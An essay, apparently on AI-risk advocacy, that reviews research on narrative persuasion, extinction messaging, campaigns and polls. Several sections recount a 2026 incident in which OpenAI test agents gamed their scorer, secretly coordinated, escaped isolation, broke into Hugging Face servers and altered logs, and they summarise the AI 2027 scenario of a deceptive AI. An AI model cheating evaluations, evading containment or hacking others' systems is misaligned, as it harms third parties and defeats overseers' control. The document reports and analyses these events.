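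Circumstances probably contributed more to the rise than the quality of Coxon's story, though Noahpinion can't say why he succeeded where the others had not. The Hugging Face attack was fresh in people's minds, an AI had just solved a famous mathematical problem, and the systems had become visibly better. The story of Kokotajlo's resignation had much the same plot as Coxon's but far less effect.

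### How a story gets past objections

In 2000 the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock described *narrative transportation*, which is being so absorbed in a story that one's attention, feelings and mental images are all focused on it. They measured it with a questionnaire that asked, for example, whether readers could picture themselves at the scene and wanted to know how the story ended. In one of their texts, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed agreed more with conclusions that the story implied, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. They also marked fewer passages when asked to point out any that seemed false. Labelling the text as fact or fiction made little difference.

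The usual explanation is that arguing back takes attention, and a story leaves people with less to spare. Someone who wants to know whether the dispatcher will reach the man in time is less likely to think of objections than someone hearing a list of reasons to regulate AI, who can stop and question each one. Stopping to question the premise would also spoil the story.

Some of the evidence is only correlational, so people who already feared psychiatric patients may have found the murder more absorbing. Green and Brock's example should also make advocates uneasy, because a story can lower resistance to false beliefs just as well as to true ones. One murder shows almost nothing about how dangerous psychiatric patients are, yet readers who were absorbed in the story drew a conclusion about them.

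The average effect of a story is modest. In 2016 Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard pooled experiments in which some people received a persuasive story and others did not. The correlation between receiving a story and moving towards its point of view was 0.17 for beliefs, 0.19 for attitudes and 0.17 for intentions. It was 0.23 for behaviour, but only five studies measured it. These results show that telling a story persuades people better than saying nothing, but not that it persuades them better than a good argument, which is the alternative an advocate has to consider when she has two minutes with a voter.

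### One break-in, several stories

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran many *agents*, copies of a model that each work through a task without step-by-step instructions, and meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some of the tasks may have had no solution, and 198 of the 898 had not been solved by any of its models before the incident. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave each other messages in shared internal software. They also reached the internet and began looking for help on other companies' systems. Starting on July 11, they broke into Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data.

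OpenAI gave outside investigators access to the agents' records. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a similar organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13 and about 700 joined the attack.

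Within hours the agents had worked out how to cheat on the test, but after reading a paper about the test, they thought the automatic scorer might reject answers obtained by cheating. The most common reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked, so they could trick it or tamper with it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent got its answer, so the agents had no need to break into another company's servers to get around it.

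Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI says its monitoring flagged suspicious activity on July 19, its staff linked it to the break-in the next day, and the company went public on July 21. It also says one of its teams had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. The investigators cannot confirm this part of the account because their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behavior, not the company's safeguards or its handling of the incident.

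These facts can support at least four stories.

| Whom the story follows | What causes the trouble | How it ends | What it suggests doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's staff | A company that ran risky tests and missed its own warnings | They contain the attack, and the company responsible decides what outsiders may investigate | Legal liability, compulsory reporting, investigators with legal powers |
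| OpenAI's security team | Gaps in the barriers around a test | The team closes the gaps and testing resumes | Better isolation and monitoring, which a company can arrange itself |
| The swarm of agents | Training that rewards a high score however an agent gets it | A later, more capable swarm wants more than a test score | Slowing down or pausing development |
| An agent that refused to take part | Pressure from other agents | Hundreds of others go ahead without it | Research into why some agents hold back |

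The first story has a careless company as its villain. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) roughly follows it, reporting that OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. It is unusual for a victim to defend the company being blamed, but this doesn't ruin the story, since a company can be liable for negligence without malice.

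METR's own recommendation fits this version. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outsiders trace an agent's misbehavior to the training that may have produced it and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash, and thought the law should compel companies to grant it after a sufficiently serious incident.

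People who tell a story with a villain are tempted to exaggerate what the villain did. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, tells readers that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI says it discovered the link itself and then notified Hugging Face. Singal's version is neater, but a critic who knows the dates could use the mistake to dismiss everything else. An advocate loses little by telling the accurate version, in which OpenAI's staff saw a warning sign in May and the agents were still loose in July.

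OpenAI's account is close to the second story, but franker than a pure security story would be. The company calls the incident a "warning shot", concedes that its training reinforced some of the cheating, and mentions slowing the growth of capabilities "when needed". It adds that other developers' models, including open-source ones, will soon be able to do the same. If a speaker ends there, a listener could easily conclude that the government should restrict open models, or that the world is safer if a careful OpenAI stays ahead, though neither conclusion follows from the break-in itself.

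Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, tells the third story. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that the hack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. He concludes that developers should probably slow down now. Ajeya Cotra, writing for herself on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one we will get. The argument's weakness is that the two missing elements largely define a takeover. Christiano states them openly, but people who retell his argument may leave them out.

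Advocates who tell the third story also have to decide whether to present the agents as villains. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved rather cautiously. An advocate who wants people to understand existential risk should probably keep this detail, even though a hateful agent would make a better villain. Part of the argument is that an AI can do terrible damage without hating anyone, and in this case several hundred agents attacked a company to pass a test.

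Few people tell the fourth story. Another reader on LessWrong asked for the name of the agent that had refused, so that people could honour and remember it. This is the only version with an AI hero, but its moral is the weakest, because nobody can write a law requiring agents to be decent.

Campaigners can also choose which characters to leave out. *Communication strategy*, from the campaign group PauseAI, tells volunteers to describe a contest between humanity and AI, not between the United States and China. Listeners who hear about two rival nations will want their own to win, which may well mean building AI faster.

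### A scenario, a documentary and an advertisement

*AI 2027* is strongest on plot. Kokotajlo and his co-authors follow a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as each of its systems helps to build the next, with a Chinese rival close behind. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their latest system is deceiving them, someone leaks a memo about it, and a committee has to decide whether to carry on. The story then has two endings. If the committee carries on, the AI eventually kills almost everyone with biological weapons. If the committee slows down, people keep control of the AI, but a very small group of them holds enormous power.

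The scenario shows step by step how superintelligence could lead to extinction, so a sceptic can point to the exact step he doesn't believe. It has no real villain, since most of its characters are responding to competition, and its authors say that neither ending is a recommendation. But it is incomplete as a way to mobilise the public, because the outcome depends on a committee and ordinary readers have no part in it. This may not matter if people in power read it, and JD Vance, the US vice-president, said in 2025 that he had.

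*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which reached cinemas in March 2026, is much closer to Ganz's model. The film-maker Daniel Roher is about to become a father and asks researchers and the heads of AI companies what sort of world his child will live in. This story of self becomes a story of us for anyone with children. For the story of now, the film-makers set up a website where viewers can demand a say in decisions about AI. Ted Tremper, one of the producers, told Shapira in *Tristan Harris and Ted Tremper are WAKING UP Humanity to AI Extinction!* that his father had leaned forward while watching and "fully got it".

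Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI doom, worried that many people agree with everything they hear in such discussions and leave thinking what a crazy world it is, but then the feeling "kind of dissipates". A producer's father is also just one sympathetic viewer. No published experiment appears to have measured the film's effect on its viewers, and ticket sales don't show how many people it persuaded. MIRI (2026) asked its supporters to buy tickets for the opening weekend and bring friends, because strong early sales would keep the film in cinemas for longer. That was a sensible way to reach more people, but it means that some of the audience already agreed with the film.

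In November 2026, MIRI launched its own campaign, *Do not accept*, a short film and website that treat AI development as a contract nobody has read. On the website, MIRI lists five "terms" that visitors are accepting: AI systems are already escaping control, the companies don't understand how these systems work, the companies keep breaking their safety promises, the result will very likely kill everyone, and nobody can stop because a rival might get there first. After each term, MIRI tells visitors that they don't have to accept it, and at the end it asks them to add their names.

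The conceit gives the campaign clear characters. The companies are the villains, everyone is a victim, and the viewer can be a small hero by refusing. The campaign also has the choice that Ganz asks for and *AI 2027* lacks. Critics have faulted the plot. In *rcc's Shortform* on LessWrong, rcc (2026) complained that the film calls artificial superintelligence a threat to everything we love without giving any reason to think so. An emotional appeal normally makes people feel bad about something and then asks them to help prevent it. Here, rcc argued, viewers feel bad about human extinction, which they already opposed, and MIRI then asks them to oppose superintelligence without showing that it leads to extinction. The film also doesn't define superintelligence, and rcc thought some viewers would confuse the term with "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

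Caleb Biddulph replied that plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know the idea of murderous AI from *The Terminator*. He thought the field had enough intellectual arguments, and that many people respond better to an emotional appeal followed by an explanation. Seth Herd thought almost any advertising was better than none, because a lack of it suggests hardly anyone cares.

Whether rcc is right depends on what viewers already believe. Most Americans in the Yahoo/YouGov poll thought it likely that humans would lose control of AI, so many viewers could fill in part of the missing plot themselves. The film may remind these people of their worry, but it will probably not create one in anyone else. Viewers who go to the website for the argument get some of it, including an explanation that developers grow AI systems instead of programming them. But the first thing they see under the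 claim that AI will very likely kill everyone is the 2023 extinction statement with its famous signatories, which does not explain why those people are worried.

The website also puts the Hugging Face incident first, and the detail it chooses makes the agents look worse than the investigators' account does. It says that one in five agents showed interest in tampering with evidence, which makes them sound like criminals hiding from the police. Greenblatt's summary does describe attempts to alter logs, but it says the agents mostly did this to make their cheating look legitimate to the scorer and "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

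### What the experiments found

None of these three works has had a controlled test, but two survey experiments bear on how advocates should write.

Charities have long known that people give more to one named child than to a famine affecting millions. In a 2007 paper, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic showed that teaching donors about this bias made them give less to the child and no more to the millions. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov found that the single child's advantage mostly disappears with a group of even eight children, however well the appeal describes each of them. These findings are discouraging for advocates who warn that AI endangers eight billion people.

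Tabi Ward and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with AI. They used ChatGPT to draft short stories about several risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the use of AI to design chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one that used statistics to show the scale of the problem, and the researchers edited them to keep length and tone similar. They recruited 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

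Concern rose after every story, and it rose significantly more when the story had an individual victim. Readers also found those versions more vivid, and in the researchers' analysis the difference in vividness accounted for the difference in concern. The overall rise is weaker evidence than the comparison between versions, because people who answer the same question before and after an alarming text can guess what the researchers hope to see. The vividness analysis is also weaker evidence, because the researchers did not randomly assign how vivid each reader found a story.

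The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was set in an imagined future, while the others came from news reports. This suggests that writers can move people with an invented victim, which is useful for existential risk because it has no real victims yet. But a nerve agent is frightening whoever designed it, and none of the risks listed above involves humanity losing control of AI. The experiment therefore supports telling stories about individual victims of catastrophic misuse, but it is an educated guess that such stories would also work for loss of control.

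The reported outcome was concern, and there is reason to doubt that policy support would follow. In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar found that television viewers who saw a report about one poor person tended to hold poor people responsible for poverty, while viewers who saw reports on general conditions were more likely to blame society. Some later policy experiments also found that an individual's story produces less support for helping people than statistics do. A viewer who watches a film about one man fooled by a deepfake may decide that the man should have been more careful. An advocate could try to prevent this by making the company's decisions part of the plot, but Ward and colleagues did not test this.

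One critic of the study objected to treating concern as a goal. He thought it a reasonable stand-in if people had come to understand something true about the world, but a bad target otherwise. The researchers had expressed a similar reservation, saying they weren't judging whether more concern is good and suggesting that the television series *Chernobyl* may have made people too afraid of nuclear power.

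The other experiment, a master's dissertation at Oxford, was about tone. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that AI was advancing fast and that future systems might cause a catastrophe because people misused them or lost control of them. The *fear* article covered only the risks, the *hope* article stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the *mixed* article moved from fear to hope.

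The fear article raised people's estimates of the risk most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. After reading the fear article, 9% of people rated existential risk at 7 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who rated it at 1 was a third of the control group's. Readers found the fear article less credible than the others, which reduced its effect.

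The articles' effects varied by policy. All three increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant. Readers of the hope article were more inclined to think that regulation would work, which probably increased their support for the agency. The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and people who felt more hopeful tended to support the pause less.

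The fear and hope articles also made people slightly more likely to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. These stated intentions are the closest either experiment came to measuring mobilisation.

The author asked readers to treat the results with caution because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the text could explain a difference. The three texts were articles, not stories with characters, so the results are more useful for deciding how to end a message than whether to tell it as a story. A message test by the Seismic Foundation, in which a storytelling message did badly, is also relevant to whether to use a story.

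### Unlikely plots, killer robots and hopeless endings

A detailed story often feels more likely than a vague one, although adding a detail can never make it more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this *conjunction fallacy* with professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave the higher probability. Both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, but the invasion made the suspension easier to imagine.

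A scenario about AI has the same problem. Suppose it has five steps: companies automate AI research, the systems become far more capable than people, they acquire goals that nobody intended, their developers fail to notice, and the systems take control. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader who finds every step believable may conclude that the ending is about 80% likely. Absorption makes this worse, because an absorbed reader is less inclined to stop and doubt each step. Strong emotion may have the same effect. Heard and Rakow, in *Examining Insensitivity to Probability in Evidence-Based Communication of Relative Risks*, studied people's tendency to discount information about probability when a scenario is rich in emotion.

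Defenders of scenarios can fairly reply that 33% is the chance of disaster by one route, not the total chance of disaster. With three independent routes at 33% each, the chance of at least one happening would be about 70%. Real routes are not independent, because most require developers to miss or ignore a problem, so the true total would be lower. Reassuring stories also depend on several things all happening, such as companies finding every serious flaw, rivals cooperating and governments acting in time. Those probabilities must be multiplied too, but people who tell reassuring stories usually don't write them down.

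The arithmetic doesn't refute the warning, but it is a reason for an advocate to keep the story separate from the estimate. She can present the story as one way a disaster could happen, then give her overall probability and her reasons for it. *AI 2027* has two endings, which helps a little by reminding readers that it doesn't predict a single future. But the endings help less than they seem to, because both depend on the same long chain of events before the committee's decision.

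Film clichés cause a different problem. Biddulph counted *The Terminator* as an advantage because it has already made people familiar with the idea that AI might kill them. In rcc's view, though, people's idea of real AI comes from bad helpdesk chatbots and jokes about AI making up facts, which are far removed from a killer robot. The cliché also leads people to look for the wrong danger. Someone who expects a machine to wake up and hate us may relax when an expert explains that AI isn't conscious, so PauseAI tells its volunteers to say that AI doesn't need to be sentient to be dangerous.

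Being fictional probably doesn't make a story less persuasive. Green and Brock's readers responded much the same whether they thought the story was true or invented, and *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, left Ronald Reagan "greatly depressed", according to his diary. But Reagan already knew that the missiles existed and would work. A film about superintelligence has to convince its audience that the technology is possible as well as that it could lead to disaster. The Hugging Face break-in, which involved no robots or hatred, is useful because it has already happened, so advocates only have to argue about what comes next.

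The last worry is that a bleak story leaves people with nothing to do. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that most people can't do anything to meaningfully change the course of AI. The psychologist Per Espen Stoknes made a related argument about climate change in *What We Think About When We Try Not to Think About Global Warming* (2015). He thought constant stories of apocalypse had made people feel guilty and helpless, so they avoided the subject.

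Experiments on fear give more support to bleak stories than Stoknes does. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled studies with more than 27,000 participants in total and found that frightening messages generally changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The messages worked better when they also told people how to avoid the danger, and the researchers found no conditions in which they reliably backfired. The Oxford dissertation adds limited support, since its fear article did not make people less willing to read or talk about AI.

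Most research on fear, however, is about things like smoking and vaccination, where a frightened person can solve the problem herself. She can't solve AI risk alone. Her signature on MIRI's website matters only if many other people sign and somebody in power notices, so a good story of now has to persuade her that this could happen. Advocates have more evidence for that than they used to. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom thezvi quotes, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. After Coxon's resignation, he went to Washington to see one representative, and by his count at least six members of Congress came through the room, asking how much time was left and what they should do.

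## Why do some advocates put existential risk first?

Soares, the president of MIRI, was speaking bluntly about AI danger long before members of Congress crowded into a room to hear him. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) urged others to do the same, especially those who work in AI policy. He suspects that many advocates feel uncomfortable talking about extinction and mistake their discomfort for evidence that the public isn't ready. MIRI campaigns openly on extinction, as do ControlAI and PauseAI. Some of their reasons for doing so would still apply even if a gentler message won more people over.

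### Naming the real worry

Soares thinks listeners take their cue from the speaker. If an advocate mentions extinction as though it were shameful to believe in, people treat it that way, and if she talks about it as an obvious and serious threat, they are more likely to take it seriously. He thinks avoiding the subject altogether is worse, because people can often tell when someone is being "fishy".

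Soares's example is SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised the people drafting it to be much more explicit about extinction. He says the bill they wrote more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, and a politician who heard that its supporters feared the end of the world might well have wondered why they were asking for reports. His description understates the bill, which would also have required companies to be able to shut down their largest models. A friend of his who helped write it drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares admits that each of them took the outcome as support for what they already thought, so it can't settle the argument.

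MIRI (2024) similarly claimed in its communications strategy that audiences are numb to ordinary political talk and know when somebody is manipulating them. It added that many people at more diplomatic organisations agree with MIRI in private but give the public a watered-down version. Coxon later made a similar accusation about people in AI companies in his resignation posts, which NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reproduces. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose words that sound sensible in the press, but that he had heard them express fear in private.

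Neither Soares nor MIRI cites research on whether listeners can tell. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the results of many experiments on lying and found that people told truth from lies only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But people in such experiments usually have only a short statement to judge. An advocate's opponents have much more time, and they can look up what she wrote about extinction on a forum years earlier.

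Soares uses "courage" to mean candour about content, not a loud or rude manner. He approves of telling someone "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death", provided the speaker believes it. He disapproves when someone who fears superintelligence talks only about terrorists making bioweapons, or says the risk deserves attention even if it is tiny. His test is whether the speaker has named the key issue. An advocate who talks to the father at the school gate about product safety and brings up extinction five minutes later would probably pass. But someone whose main worry is unemployment would fail by opening with extinction. His argument is therefore for leading with whatever one fears most, and it supports leading with extinction only for people who fear that most.

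One reader of the essay thought it was a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the listener doesn't see it that way, because the listener may wonder whether the speaker thinks they're an idiot. The reader recommended stating the worry plainly while admitting that parts of it are disputed. Soares largely agreed.

### Asking for enough

MIRI wants the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI everywhere until people know how to build it safely. Its staff expect ordinary politics to turn most laws into ineffective compromises, because lawmakers form coalitions by trading concessions. They think lawmakers will pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understand that superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, including their own children.

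Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who builds it. If so, a careful company or a friendly government is no protection, and a law in one country does little good. They suggest an international treaty under which nobody could own more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without outside monitoring. Voters worried about unemployment might ask for retraining or a tax on automation, and parents worried about chatbots might ask for age limits, but neither worry gives people much reason to support inspecting chips in other countries.

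In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, published in September 2026, ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti applied the same reasoning to a smaller remedy, slowing AI development. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for "pacing" development, and Miotti replied that merely slowing down would do nothing to reduce the threat of extinction. That claim is too strong, since safety researchers could use the extra time.

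The dispute also exposes a gap in MIRI's argument, because fear of extinction may be necessary for a worldwide halt but is not enough to bring one about. Amodei signed the 2023 extinction statement, and ControlAI quotes him putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe between 10 and 25 per cent, yet he asks for a slower race rather than a ban. A lawmaker who comes to believe that extinction is a real possibility may well favour the same remedy.

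Naming extinction can also make a request narrower. Miotti wants to prohibit superintelligence but leave alone the AI he considers vital for defence, science and the economy. 80,000 Hours warns that if people who write to politicians aren't specific, the office may group them with everyone who has a broader concern about AI. The reply could then be about another issue, such as deepfakes.

An advocate who only wants independent testing or incident reports doesn't need to raise existential risk, since Engagious' participants supported such rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. But it is hard to think of a lesser danger that would justify a worldwide halt. MIRI accepts that some people may take it less seriously or stop inviting it in the short term, and is counting on keeping its reputation for straight talk.

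### Making the view respectable

An official may worry about extinction but keep quiet because she assumes her colleagues would laugh. If several of them share her worry, each one's silence reinforces the others' mistaken assumption. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which warns of extinction, aimed to break this kind of silence. Its web page says that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share them. Common knowledge means that everybody knows something and knows that everybody else knows it.

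Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity in a process that could start within three years. Soares can't share the details, and one official's opinion is little guide to what other officials think.

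Soares has better evidence from his search for people to endorse the book. He and Yudkowsky approached seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People they reached through distant acquaintances, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, also responded well. Soares also reports that few of the celebrities he emailed without an introduction replied, and that most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately but not publicly. That fits his view that officials are hiding their worries, but fits less well with his hope that the world is ready to discuss them.

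In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute got a much more unusual mix of people to call publicly for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, they included the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. A politician who opposes superintelligence can now point to somebody respectable on her own side of politics who agrees with her.

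The word "extinction" appears only in the preamble to the 30-word statement, at the end of a list that begins with people becoming economically obsolete. One signatory, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, complained about AI that grooms children and turns everyone into "slop junkies". So at least some people can support a ban on superintelligence without extinction being their main reason, which is awkward for anyone who thinks only extinction can justify one.

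PauseAI's supporters publicise this view by marching. Its British branch led hundreds of people through London in November 2026, after more than 300 had marched in February. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quotes Chris, a 33-year-old marcher who said superintelligence could wipe out human life and called for an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems. He also apologised twice for sounding like science fiction. Soares would probably dislike the apology, though it might disarm a passer-by who had never heard the argument.

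### What 125 politicians signed

ControlAI has the most concrete results. In December 2024 it began contacting British politicians it had no connection with and briefing them on extinction risk "without mincing words" (Miotti, *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, 2026). In its latest dated count, from May 5, 2026, 125 politicians had signed its statement, 93 of them in the UK Parliament and 32 in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. lgonza (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, reports that about three staff held more than 160 meetings, and that roughly half of the politicians who had not already supported the cause signed after a meeting. The analysis comes from members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they disclose.

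The statement is milder than the briefings. Its signatories agree that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and that the UK should introduce the binding regulation it has already promised. A cautious MP could agree to all of this without expecting extinction or wanting a ban. Still, many politicians have signed a statement that uses the word "extinction", more than some advocates expected.

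lgonza compares the campaign with eight others. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, won over 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, and a campaign for a referendum on leaving the European Union won 87 MPs in about a year. Both started with an issue that everybody in Parliament had heard of, so ControlAI's pace is impressive. But none of the eight gave politicians a gentler message about AI, and nobody knows whether three people giving briefings about fraud and unemployment would have collected 80 signatures or 300. Miotti's own explanation, in California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, is that most lawmakers had never heard of superintelligence or its dangers. If so, some of the credit may belong to the briefings themselves, whatever they opened with.

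All 125 signed before the Hugging Face break-in, so that incident can't explain their support. Their signatures show that advocates can win over some politicians with the extinction argument even without a recent disaster to mention. ControlAI has also found support for a stronger request in Canada, where its *Campaign Statement* includes an international ban on superintelligence. One MP signed it on behalf of all Bloc Québécois MPs.

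Even ControlAI frames its draft laws around national security rather than extinction. Its British bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can evade or disable the human authorities, as Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that treating AI as a security issue matters more than whether Britain bans superintelligence, because governments accept economic costs for security that they would refuse for ordinary technology policy. That suggests a modest role for the extinction argument, which may persuade a minister to hand responsibility for AI to the security services, though a serious enough cyberattack could also do so.

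### Two surveys before and after

In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Alexia Georgiadis tested whether news about extinction risk changed people's minds. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes ten online surveys, each of 50 Americans or Dutch people. Participants answered questions about human extinction before and after reading an article or watching a video about the danger of AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Depending on the article or video, between 26% and 64% of participants moved AI up their list of likely causes of extinction or added it to the list. Videos raised the estimates more than articles did.

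She had no control group and did not check whether the effect lasted. As in Ward and colleagues' experiment, people may also have guessed what answer she hoped for. The study is still reasonable evidence that in 2023 many people had not thought about AI as a cause of extinction and would consider it once somebody brought it up.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, used a similar method at a talk about the book at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

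| Familiarity with the argument beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but it could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

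These people had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate before Soares spoke was ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given in 2023, though the researchers weren't told to assume that nobody would impede the companies. Among Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey, only about 40% agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority. The result for newcomers is the useful one for Soares because it suggests that a blunt talk doesn't drive away curious people who know little about the subject. But there were only 15 newcomers, and they answered minutes after hearing from a speaker who is also a co-author of the study. Neither study compared the extinction message with a message on another topic or measured whether anyone went on to act.

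### September 2026

On September 8, Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a series of posts on X that drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so it was hard to accuse him of promoting the company. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that both men added that current models are not an extinction threat.

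This was what Soares had been asking for, on a scale no advocate could have paid for. But it is a messy test of his advice, because polls from later in the month can't separate its effects from those of other events. OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in seven weeks earlier, outside investigators had published their findings in late August, and company heads called for slower development within days of Coxon's posts.

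Polls show widespread fear of AI. In a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults from September 13 to 15, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate risk, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The second poll had 1,277 respondents, so the three-point rise could easily be due to chance.

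Much of this fear already existed. YouGov (2025) found growing concern about AI ending the human race well before any of these events. In late May and early June, 27% of registered voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The published results of the two September polls don't repeat any extinction question from earlier in the year, so they can't show how many people the warnings convinced.

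The clearest change was in salience. Shor compared the week of the jump with a year that already included the break-in and seven weeks of news about it, so the break-in alone can't explain the jump. An insider's warning alone can't explain it either, since earlier warnings had much less effect. Coxon himself pointed to the break-in, and the journalist Stephen Witt wrote in the New York Times that week that rogue agents had convinced him that a global pause was needed, according to Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'*. Probably the incidents made people readier to believe insiders, who gave them a reason to think the incidents were only the beginning.

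Even so, most people wanted milder restrictions than MIRI or ControlAI wants. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely, partly because people hoped for medical breakthroughs and wanted to stay ahead of China. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

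Americans had just heard an Anthropic scientist put the odds of extinction at more than one in ten, and their most popular response was to go more slowly. That is discouraging for anyone who expects people to demand a halt once they hear about extinction. But they may have picked up the proposal that company heads were making at the time, and MIRI could reasonably be pleased that three in ten chose to stop.

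Even fewer people acted on the fear. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a hypothetical reader who sees Hubinger's warning, mentions it to whoever is in the room, and within the hour asks a chatbot to draft an email.

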